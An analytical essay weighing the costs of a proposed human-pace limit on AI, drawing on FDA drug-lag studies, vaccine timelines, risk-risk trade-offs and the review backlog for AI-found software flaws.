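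Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, adapt the same model to a treatment that slows ageing itself, and set the value of a statistical life at $11.5 million. Slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy is worth $37.6 trillion, and adding ten years $366.8 trillion. The sums are so large because slower ageing lowers the risks of heart attack and cancer together and keeps people healthier in the years they gain, whereas a patient saved from a heart attack may die of cancer soon afterwards. At age 40, people in the model would pay about $334,000 for a year of life gained through slower ageing, but about $199,000 for a year added while their health declined as usual.

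Scott and colleagues convert the ten-year gain into $7.2 trillion a year at 2% interest, which is also roughly the cost of a one-year delay. No such treatment exists, so someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI would deliver one, and that a limit would delay it by a year, would put the expected cost of the limit at $360 billion. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. An earlier study valued a gain of 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. When Scott and colleagues matched its discount rate, value of life and age group, their own model still gave $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining gap to the earlier study's assumption that benefits arrive gradually, as they do with most medicines. They also warn that the full value depends on wide access, which a high price would reduce.

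### Counting the cost in deaths

Some opponents of slowing AI measure the cost in lives rather than money. About 150,000 to 170,000 people die each day, or 55 to 62 million a year. In one version of this argument, a ten-year pause would kill 680 million people, about 8% of everyone alive. That total is based on 68 million deaths a year, to allow for an ageing population.

That total is right only if AI would have ended nearly all deaths, in every country, from the day the pause began. Even a very good drug has to go through trials and be manufactured. Many people already die because they can't get existing medicines. Some deaths, such as those in wars, are not medical problems.

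A more careful estimate accounts for the share of deaths AI would prevent and the delay before its treatments reach patients. Suppose 60 million people die each year, AI would eventually prevent 10% of those deaths, and its treatments reach patients eight years after AI becomes able to design them. Without a pause, six million fewer people would die each year from year 8 onwards. A ten-year pause would delay this until year 18, resulting in 60 million more deaths, a tenth of the estimate if AI prevented all deaths. None of these additional deaths would occur in the first eight years, and 48 million would occur after the pause ended.

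In this example the lag moves the deaths later without changing their number. It still matters, because it gives other researchers time to close the gap. If they would have found the same treatments by year 15 without better AI, the paused world catches up then, and the cost falls to 42 million. When nothing closes the gap, the number of deaths is the yearly total times the share prevented times the length of the delay:

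| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Ten-year delay | One-year delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 million | 60 million | 10 million |
| 25% | 150 million | 15 million | 2.5 million |
| 10% | 60 million | 6 million | 1 million |
| 1% | 6 million | 600,000 | 100,000 |

The ten-year column describes a long pause in AI development during which existing models produce none of these treatments. A human-pace limit belongs nearer the right of the table. If AI can speed up only a fifth of a drug's ten-year development, the limit delays each drug by 0.8 years. If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, that delay leads to 4.8 million deaths that would otherwise have been prevented, still far more than most policies cause. This amounts to about 14 million years of life if each person would have lived three more years, and 192 million if each would have lived forty.

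Kelsey Piper, a journalist who wants AI development to go much more slowly, described the cost of delay in her 2023 essay *The Costs of Caution*. She was answering a man who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of terminally ill people, who had no time to wait. Piper wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, that five million families a year bury a child under five, and that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and she expected that AI able to match them could run as hundreds of millions of copies. She argued that someone who thought a cure for cancer might come in 2200 should therefore see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

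Piper's argument is strongest where a shortage of researchers, rather than the length of trials, holds medicine back. It is weaker for the children, since vaccines and cheap treatments already exist for many of the illnesses that kill them. Their families need money and clinics. Faster economic growth could help provide both, which is why Piper counts growth among the benefits of AI.

Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that speeding up advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted to slow it down, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high to her.

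Others who share her caution hope to avoid much of the harm by slowing only the most capable general models and letting specialised medical AI advance faster. Frontier pacing could work that way, though an AI that can design medicines may also be able to design viruses. A human-pace limit would apply to the medical systems too, and whether many people died as a result would depend on how long the systems' output waited for a person to check it.

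## What slow drug approval has cost, and what that says about AI

Drug companies in the United States have worked under something like a human-pace limit for decades, because they may not sell a new medicine until reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have examined the evidence and approved it. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to measure the cost of the resulting drug lag, the delay between when a useful medicine could reach patients and when regulation allows it to. Their studies show what can happen when an industry has to wait for people to check its work, though some of the best-known numbers are based on guesses.

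### The 1962 law

A 1938 law required the FDA to approve every new drug for safety. In 1962, after the tranquilliser thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. These also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and gave the FDA control over the testing of experimental drugs. Gieringer (1985) reports in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that developing a drug took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by 1976, while the cost rose 10 to 20 times, to about $24 million.

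In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the law's costs and benefits. He predicted from earlier trends in the drug market that companies would have introduced about 41 new medicines a year without the law, compared with the 16 they did introduce. The number of new medicines also fell by 54% relative to Britain.

The law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, so the fall in new drugs would have done no harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested this using the American Medical Association's drug ratings. According to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), Peltzman found that drugs rated ineffective took a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. New drugs as a group also kept their sales no better than before, although the FDA now certified that they worked. Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax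 on prescriptions.

The main objection is that something other than the law may have caused the fall in new drugs, since the fall began some months before the law took effect and other countries had a similar decline. Gieringer, who also thinks the law did more harm than good, accepts this and suggests that companies may have become more cautious because thalidomide had frightened the public. The comparison with Britain removes any trend that both countries shared, but not the effect of any stronger reaction to thalidomide in America. The economist Steven Wiggins used only data from the 1970s and still estimated that regulation had cut the introduction of new drugs by 60%. Peltzman's conclusion that the law reduced the number of new drugs is therefore fairly secure, but the law may not account for all 25 missing drugs a year.

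Peltzman's way of valuing the missing drugs is also open to criticism. He inferred what drugs were worth to patients from what they spent on them, but Gieringer points out that worthless patent medicines once sold extremely well.

Casey Mulligan, a University of Chicago economist, revisited the question using two later policy changes. One concerned generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. The FDA has already found the original drug effective and doctors have used it for years, so patients gain little protection from a slow review of the copy. In 2015 the median generic still waited 42 months for approval. Two years later, a new FDA commissioner and a new law gave priority to drugs with few manufacturers. Approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Inflation-adjusted retail drug prices, which had risen 3.7% over the previous two years, fell 1.5% over the next two. Mulligan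 estimates that consumers gained more from the added competition than they lost from weaker incentives to invent drugs, though changes in public health insurance may explain part of the price drop.

Mulligan thinks the result supports Peltzman. It does show that waiting for review can be costly when the review adds little, but it can't be used to estimate how many new drugs the 1962 law prevented. In AI-assisted work, the closest parallel to a generic drug is a result that a computer has already verified, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Having a person read such a proof line by line would add little safety.

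### What British patients got first

A comparison with Britain shows the lag more directly. Wardell (1973) found in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* that from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. By around 1980, the FDA was taking 34 months to decide on an application, though the law required a decision within six, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*.

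The gap persisted from 1977 to 1987, according to *The drug lag*, a later study of the same two countries. Britain was first to introduce 114 drugs and the United States 41. For drugs that both countries eventually had, the average lead was 60.7 months when Britain was ahead and 28.9 months when the United States was. The British lead was longest for respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years, and shortest for drugs against infections, at 0.8 years. These figures don't measure how much good the drugs did. Some of the drugs that Americans missed were probably useless, and companies may have had their own reasons for starting in Britain.

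Critics of the FDA therefore looked for a delayed drug that plainly saved lives, and chose beta-blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart. Econlib, an online economics library, dates their arrival to 1967 in Europe and 1976 in the United States. The FDA delayed approval because it feared that long-term use might cause malignant tumours, and it ordered long-term animal studies. Critics replied that beta-blockers would save at least 10,000 American lives a year, a figure Wardell had given for practolol, one drug in the family.

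Gieringer gives different dates because he separates the drugs' uses. The FDA approved the first beta-blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain, but only for a few conditions. It first approved one for preventing second heart attacks, the use that could save thousands of lives, in November 1981. That approval, of timolol, came seven months after a trial had shown that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so Gieringer estimates that the delay caused 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. He adds that there was some clinical evidence for beta-blockers as early as 1974. If the FDA should have acted then, the delay lasted seven years and caused 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

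The second estimate is twelve times the first because it counts a delay twelve times as long. Choosing between them requires judging whether the 1974 evidence was good enough to act on, as the FDA had to at the time. Both estimates assume that every patient who could benefit would have received the drug immediately. Doctors were much slower to adopt drugs for high blood pressure. In the early 1960s, a decade after the first of these drugs appeared, only about 12% of people with the condition had it under control.

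*Testing times*, a history of practolol, describes it as Britain's first drug disaster after thalidomide. Patients made about 1,000 injury claims, 100 of them for severe harm, and doctors recognised the side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use. Gieringer notes that practolol's maker never applied to sell it in the United States, so the FDA can't have blocked it. American doctors could also have prescribed propranolol to heart patients without the FDA's approval for that use, though few like to do so. Still, if beta-blockers really saved thousands of lives a year, that benefit far outweighed 100 severe injuries. The case shows that people died because of the lag, but it doesn't establish that the number was 10,000 a year.

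### Deaths from delay and injuries avoided

Gieringer then estimated the harm done by the whole lag. He took eleven diseases for which new drugs had helped cut American death rates between 1950 and 1977, and asked medical experts how much of each decline the drugs had caused. The table shows his estimate, with the two intermediate steps inferred from his totals.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
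| Fall in yearly deaths due to new drugs, 1950–77, per 100,000 people | 50 | 102 |
| Average fall for each year of new drugs, per 100,000 people | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Lives a year saved by each year of new drugs, in a population of about 200 million | 3,700 | 7,600 |
| Lives lost per decade if all drugs arrive one year late | 37,000 | 76,000 |
| The same, with delays of 8 months (low) and 19 months (high) | 21,000 | 120,000 |

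The last row gives his well-known range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade. The low end also leaves out tuberculosis, because the main drugs for it appeared before 1950.

Gieringer calls these "best guess" estimates, and about three-quarters of the lives come from high blood pressure and stroke. The 8 and 19 months are the FDA's average approval times for important new drugs after it had sped up its reviews, so he counts the entire review as avoidable delay. Most of the lives in his table also come from drugs that the FDA approved before 1962, when its reviews were much shorter. But he leaves out the harm from disabling illness and from drugs that companies never developed.

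To estimate the benefit of FDA review, Gieringer listed the drug accidents between 1950 and 1980 that caused at least 100 deaths or disabling injuries. Together these caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 injuries worldwide. He calculated that if the United States had suffered at the same rate as other developed countries, it would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries over the 30 years. He rounded this up to 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

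Most of those casualties are injuries, while the other side of the comparison counts deaths, so the harm from slow approval looks even larger next to the benefits. But Gieringer's list includes only harm that somebody noticed and traced to a drug. Thalidomide's effects were easy to recognise because so many babies had the same rare deformities, but a slightly higher risk of heart attacks would have been much harder to detect. His list also depends on luck. If the FDA had approved thalidomide, there might have been 10,000 to 19,000 more American victims, as many as his worst case allows for in one or two decades. He thinks further animal tests might well have missed the danger, because 13 of 22 later animal experiments did.

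If FDA reviews caused only a tenth of the delay that Gieringer assumes, that delay would account for 2,100 to 12,000 deaths per decade, close to his estimate of the casualties avoided. His conclusion that delay led to more deaths than it prevented is plausible, but it would be uncertain if the delay were that much smaller.

### Paying for faster reviews

Congress tried to shorten the lag without lowering the standard of proof. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs and use the money to hire staff. A full application cost $100,000 in 1993 and $573,500 by 2004, and the fees eventually covered nearly half the cost of reviews. In return, the FDA promised to complete 90% of urgent reviews within six months and 90% of the others within twelve, later shortened to ten. Completing a review only meant giving a full answer, which could be a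 request for more evidence.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, studied 662 drugs to measure the effect of the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Approval took an average of 28.2 months in the six years before the law and 16.1 months in its second phase, from 1997 to 2002. Approval times were already falling by about 2% a year, so the researchers credited the law only with the decline beyond that trend. Using sales figures, they estimated that the earlier arrival of 284 drugs was worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, compared with about $0.9 billion in fees.

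Their best-known figure is that the law saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They calculated it by dividing the $18 billion to $31 billion by $100,000, their lower value for a year of life, not by counting patients who lived longer. At their higher value of $300,000, the same gain equals 60,000 to 103,000 life-years.

They compared this with the harm from drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons. About 2 to 3% of drugs were withdrawn both before and after the law, but with so few withdrawals, a real change could easily have been missed. So they estimated a worst case by adding up the deaths in the FDA's database of side-effect reports for nine drugs that were approved under the new law and later withdrawn. They converted the 3,252 deaths into about 56,000 lost life-years, of which 21,815 were from the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx).

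Philipson and colleagues call this estimate of the loss an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the FDA would never have approved these drugs without the law, that the drugs did no good, and that the people who died would otherwise have lived as long as anyone else. But their database includes only reported deaths. If someone taking a painkiller has a heart attack, the doctor may not suspect the drug or report it. The total also leaves out about 16,000 people who were hospitalized and survived. If a life-year is valued at $100,000, the gain is three to five and a half times the loss, but at $300,000 the low estimate of the gain barely exceeds the loss. Philipson also advised the head of the FDA during part of the research period.

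The law made approvals faster and probably did more good than harm, but the published figures make the size of the net benefit look much more certain than it is.

### Deadlines and mistakes

The law gave the FDA both more reviewers and stricter deadlines, which may have affected safety differently. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, studied the deadlines with Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker. The Harvard News Office (2008) quotes him as saying that the FDA approved many drugs "right up against the deadline". The three found that those drugs were more likely to have safety problems later.

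The FDA then found errors in their data. The researchers had first reported that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn or received the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. After corrections, the figures were 15% of 88 drugs (about 13) and 5% of 226 (about 11), according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and said the FDA had missed many too. With numbers this small, a few more corrections could change the result.

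Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety alerts, severe warnings and withdrawals. They suspect that hurried reviewers cut short the last stage of their work, when they decide on the label warnings and the plans for managing risk. They knew of few earlier studies of deadlines and decision quality, but cite a 2008 study by the economist Mary Olson.

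In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli repeated Carpenter and colleagues' analysis with a cleaned data set and controls they thought it should have included. They found no robust or statistically significant link between the deadline and later trouble. A simpler explanation for the original result is that drugs with worrying evidence take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, in which case the deadline would not have caused the trouble.

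The dispute matters for a human-pace limit because hiring more checkers and giving checkers less time are both ways to reduce the delay such a limit causes. The evidence that deadlines caused harm is disputed, but they did encourage last-minute decisions. Carpenter and his co-authors, quoted in the Psychiatric Times, recommend "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines".

### The 2020 vaccines

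The COVID-19 vaccines showed how much the usual timetable could change. Moderna finalised the genetic sequence for its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and had made a first batch for trials by 7 February. In March, the director of the US institute for infectious diseases told the Senate that a vaccine would take at least 12 to 18 months, largely because of the FDA's approval process. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. By the end of the month, manufacturers had distributed at least 14 million doses.

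Operation Warp Speed, a $20 billion federal programme, helped fund research, ordered doses and supported large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The FDA also streamlined its approvals, but the companies still ran controlled trials. Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies normally do one after another, which is expensive because some of the work may be wasted.

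Mulligan estimates that a further six months' delay would have cost the United States about a trillion dollars. His simplest method takes 500,000 deaths a year, assumes that the vaccine prevents 90% of them, and multiplies by half a year and by $2.1 million per death:

0.5 × 500,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million = $0.47 trillion

He uses a low value of a statistical life because most of the people who died were old or already ill. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, the same 225,000 deaths would cost $3.2 trillion. His other method also counts the value of the normal life that people gave up to avoid infection, and yields $0.7 trillion to $2 trillion.

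These sums show the value of six months, but not whether the FDA could safely have saved another six. The vaccines were also unusually well suited to fast development, because demand was high, the government paid much of the cost, and the disease was spreading so widely that trials could get results quickly. Money would save less time with a disease that progresses slowly, such as the lung scarring that rentosertib targets.

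Mulligan also points out that patients make other choices while a regulator deliberates. During the pandemic, a fifth of American adults skipped or delayed care for serious health problems to avoid infection, and no regulator had tested whether that was safe. In 2010 the FDA arranged for the opioid painkiller OxyContin to be reformulated so that it was harder to abuse. Several studies conclude that many users moved to heroin and then to illicit fentanyl, and Mulligan argues that the additional overdose deaths far outnumbered any the change prevented.

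### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can make what statisticians call a Type I error, approving a drug that is useless or harmful, or a Type II error, rejecting one that works. Approving a good drug late is a milder Type II error, since it harms only the patients who needed the drug during the delay.

The public can identify the victims of a harmful drug more easily than the victims of a delayed one. The parents of a child harmed by thalidomide knew which drug was responsible. The family of a man who died of a second heart attack in 1979 could not know that timolol might have saved him. A statistician could estimate that timolol would have prevented some thousands of such deaths, but could not identify which ones. In *Quotations*, a collection of economists' opinions on the FDA, Peltzman writes that the victims of a delayed drug "merely failed to swallow a good one in time". The economist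 Alex Tabarrok writes of an "invisible graveyard" in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015).

Both argue that this makes regulators too cautious, because an official who approves a dangerous drug may face newspaper stories and hearings, while one who delays a good drug seldom hears about it. The collection lists 35 economists in favour of looser rules and three exceptions. Its compilers share the majority's view, so the count shows that the view is common among economists but not how common. The people harmed by an approved drug aren't always more visible than those harmed by delay. The patients who died of heart attacks on Vioxx were also hard to identify, and people with incurable diseases have campaigned loudly for faster approvals.

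### How strict a regulator should be

The best balance between approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones depends on the disease. The FDA normally wants a trial in which a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of looking effective. Companies usually make the trial large enough to have about an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated which rates would do patients the least harm.

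Their expected cost of a trial, counted in patients' health and not in money, is

expected cost = ½ × (N × c1 × α + n × c1) + ½ × (N × c2 × β + γ × n × N × c2)

N is the number of people with the disease and n is the number of patients who get the drug in the trial. α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β is the chance of rejecting a good one. c1 is the harm to each patient who takes a useless drug with side effects, and c2 is the harm to each patient who goes without a good drug. The first bracket is the cost if the drug doesn't work, including the harm to patients in the trial. The second is the cost if it does, and its last term covers the delay to everyone else from adding patients to the trial. γ, which measures that delay, is set at 0.00004. The factors of one half come from the assumption that the drug has an even chance of working.

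They took c1 and c2 from data on death and disability, using a scale on which 0 is full health and 1 is death. The harm from side effects is 0.07 for every disease. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so missing a good drug for it is about ten times as bad for a patient as taking a useless one. Prostate cancer scores 0.05, which makes the useless drug slightly worse. They then looked for the trial size and the α that made the expected cost smallest:

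| Disease | Harm from going without a good drug | Best chance of approving a useless one | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
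| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

All of these trials would recognise a good drug at least 98% of the time. The standard 2.5% limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal limits of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

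The generous 27.9% threshold for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that a drug has an even chance of working. On that assumption, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked and the FDA kept the same threshold, about 72% of approved drugs would be useless, and the best threshold would be much stricter. A looser threshold could itself lower the share of candidates that work, since companies would have more reason to test weak drugs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) models that response, with the rate of false approvals depending on trial costs, expected profits and companies' appetite for risk. The severity scores are also crude. Prostate cancer gets a low score because most men who have it are not close to death, but a man with an advanced case might prefer the odds in the table's first row.

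The FDA published draft guidance in 2026 on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), companies that use these methods can sometimes run smaller or shorter trials, but they must meet stricter requirements for testing the trial design in advance.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

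If a human-pace limit on AI delayed a cure by two years, nobody could name the people who died because of the delay, as with slow drug approval. An AI system that poisoned a water supply would be widely reported, so a government running such a limit would be under some pressure to make it too strict. AI companies, which have a great deal of money, would press for a looser limit, as drug companies do.

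The lesson about reviewers also applies to AI. The user-fee law sped up the FDA by paying for more reviewers, just as hiring a second scientist would speed up a laboratory whose experiments are waiting for approval, and the fees were a small fraction of the estimated gain. Companies that profit from faster AI-assisted work could pay for people to check it, which would shorten the delays caused by a human-pace limit without weakening the limit. But the FDA needed reviewers in one profession, while a human-pace limit would need them in all professions, some of which can't train people quickly. And if companies pay for checkers but also set them tight deadlines, the result may be the empty approvals that Aguirre warns about.

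People would also look for ways around a limit, as they did when the FDA made OxyContin harder to abuse. A scientist whose employer insists on slow approvals might use an AI model at home without any checks. This would matter more if people could easily get AI tools that the limit did not cover.

Drugs are a weaker comparison for the harms of AI. The worst drug in Gieringer's list injured about 10,000 people, and companies could stop selling it once doctors understood the problem. Vioxx stayed on sale for about five years, but it harmed only the people who took it. Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula multiplies the harm to each patient by the number of patients, which works only if harm is limited in this way. An AI system that copied itself to other computers, or helped someone make a new virus, could harm people who never used it. It might also be impossible to withdraw, so a different kind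 of model is needed to account for harm that can't be undone.

Most of what a human-pace limit would cover is different, though. A bad drug molecule suggested by AI does about as much damage as any other bad molecule, and the trials the FDA requires would normally catch it. For medicines, a new limit would add a second check before the existing one, so it would prevent little harm to patients and delay new drugs further. The case for checking is stronger for AI agents that act directly on computer systems, where nothing comparable to the FDA catches mistakes before they do damage.

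Regulators also know what they are testing. A drug has a dose, a disease and a group of patients, and a trial can estimate how often it helps or harms them. People use an AI model for thousands of purposes, many of which its makers did not foresee. Nobody has measured how often a scientist who reviews AI proposals approves a bad one or rejects a good one, so we have no values of α and β for the formula. A human-pace limit could still vary in strictness with the stakes, as the formula does. It might let AI rank molecules for pancreatic cancer with light supervision and require several signatures before an agent changes the software that runs a power grid.

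The last difference is scope. When the FDA held back beta-blockers, British doctors went on prescribing them, and their experience showed Americans the benefits they were missing. Reports from Europe also warned the United States about thalidomide. If all countries adopted a human-pace limit, no country would be far enough ahead to show the others such benefits or harms. The limit would also slow the tools researchers use to make other discoveries, so delays in one field would spread to others, which seldom happens when a drug is late.

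Gieringer's figures can still give a rough estimate of the deaths from delaying medicines alone. In today's American population of 340 million, the drugs introduced in one year at the old pace would prevent about 6,300 to 12,800 deaths a year. If AI made that progress ten times as fast, as Amodei expects, and a limit held each drug back by 0.8 years, as in the earlier example, the delay would cause about 50,000 to 100,000 American deaths a year for as long as progress continued at that rate. This estimate covers only drugs that arrive late. If scientists under the limit could direct fewer projects, some drugs would never arrive, and Peltzman's work on missing medicines would be a better guide to the loss than Wardell's work on late ones.

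## When the limit also slows defence and safety work

A human-pace limit could delay protection against harm as well as benefits such as new medicines. If a repair to a hospital's software comes late, for example, the hospital stays open to attack in the meantime. People use AI to find flaws in software, prepare for epidemics and make AI itself safer, so slowing that work can raise some dangers while the limit reduces others. When a measure against one danger increases another, risk analysts call the second a countervailing risk.

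### Weighing one risk against another

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed the idea in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. Esty's review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, explains their four types of countervailing risk, which differ by whether the new danger resembles the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of danger | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
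| Different kind of danger | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Putting less chlorine in drinking water is a substitution, because it lowers the risk of cancer but raises the risk of infection for the same people. Cleaning up a toxic waste site can be a transformation, because it protects the neighbours from cancer but exposes the workers to accidents.

Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, argues that regulators should make this difference as large as possible:

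net effect = target risk removed − countervailing risk added

By 1997, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, a net gain of 132 lives. A weaker airbag would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults. Wiener prefers a "smart" airbag that does better on both counts, which he calls a "risk-superior" solution. He adds that most of the examples need careful study and that safety rules have almost certainly done more good than harm overall.

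*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* extends the framework to global catastrophes and uses advanced AI as one example, because AI could reduce several risks while creating new ones. If a human-pace limit slowed AI safety research, it would add to the danger it was meant to reduce, which is an offset. If it delayed security fixes to hospital software, patients would face more cyber break-ins so that everyone could face less risk from AI.

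Graham and Wiener found that regulators often ignore countervailing risks that fall outside their remit or affect people with no voice in the decision. An agency enforcing a human-pace limit would probably be held responsible for AI accidents, but not for a cyberattack on a hospital still waiting for a software fix.

### The backlog of software repairs

Suppose AI finds 500 software flaws a week, and people can review fixes for 200. The backlog grows by 300 a week and reaches 15,600 after a year. If reviewers take the flaws in the order they were found, a flaw found at the end of that year waits 78 weeks. Attackers can search the same software with their own AI tools, and they don't have to obey the limit.

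The backlog matters less if reviewers can tell which flaws are dangerous. If 50 of the 500 are serious and people fix those first, none of the serious ones has to wait. But sorting them also takes time.

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Within about a month, the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The figures for 22 May come from a post on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), and those for 2 November come from Anthropic (2026). The weekly averages are calculated from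 these two sets of figures.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 | +638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

The backlog of reported flaws grew by 126 a week. It would have grown much faster if Anthropic had reported every flaw it found, but the company describes human review as the rate-limiting step. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

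The danger of this backlog depends on the quality of the findings, which outsiders can't fully check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. However, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated another six as minor, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Those reports came from a newer service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

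VulnCheck, a security company, also counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic reports 629. The ledger is probably out of date, since VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. More worryingly, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, so other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait. Most of them may be defenders, but attackers can search the same software.

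*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, thinks the surge in fixes may have peaked.

A legal limit would change little for volunteers who already work as fast as they can. Anthropic in effect applies a human-pace limit to itself. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a researcher normally reviews each report, and the company tries to agree on a pace with any project due to receive many. The harm from a stricter rule would come from blocking faster ways to make repairs. Companies using an Anthropic tool that proposes fixes repaired over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 700 a week. That is 30 times the open-source rate, though Anthropic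 attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code.

Better tools can also reduce the amount of checking people have to do. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which people and software reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. AI now writes fixes too. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of Linux received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. A limit would allow both practices as long as a person understood and approved each change.

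### When repairs outrun checking

Rushed security fixes may have contributed to a series of failures in November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes technical problems that hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. Bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws were to blame, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Rushed fixes may not explain every failure, and the government said it had no sign that the failures were connected.

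People had approved at least some of these fixes. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, says that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Aguirre's chief executive, who can only click "yes, go ahead", is in a similar position. A human-pace limit would have required those people to understand what each fix might break. That would have taken longer, but it might have prevented some of the outages.

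Delays in fixing security flaws are also dangerous. Two US senators warned in a letter that testing and installing fixes can take weeks or months (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Anil Madhavapeddy says AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves defenders less time to respond (InfoQ, 2026, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*).

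Graham and Wiener's subtraction can compare the two dangers. Let q be the chance that a hurried fix causes an outage, and e the chance that attackers exploit the flaw if the fix has to wait. O is the cost of an outage and A the cost of an attack. For each fix that a limit holds back for checking,

net effect = q × O − e × A

assuming that checking would catch every bad fix. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic, so e is about 0.45%. If an attack costs ten times as much as an outage, holding fixes back reduces harm only if more than 4.5% of the hurried ones would cause an outage. Nobody has published a figure for q, and an estimate of e from two cases is very rough. Many of the 442 flaws may have had fixes already, so the rate could be higher for those that don't.

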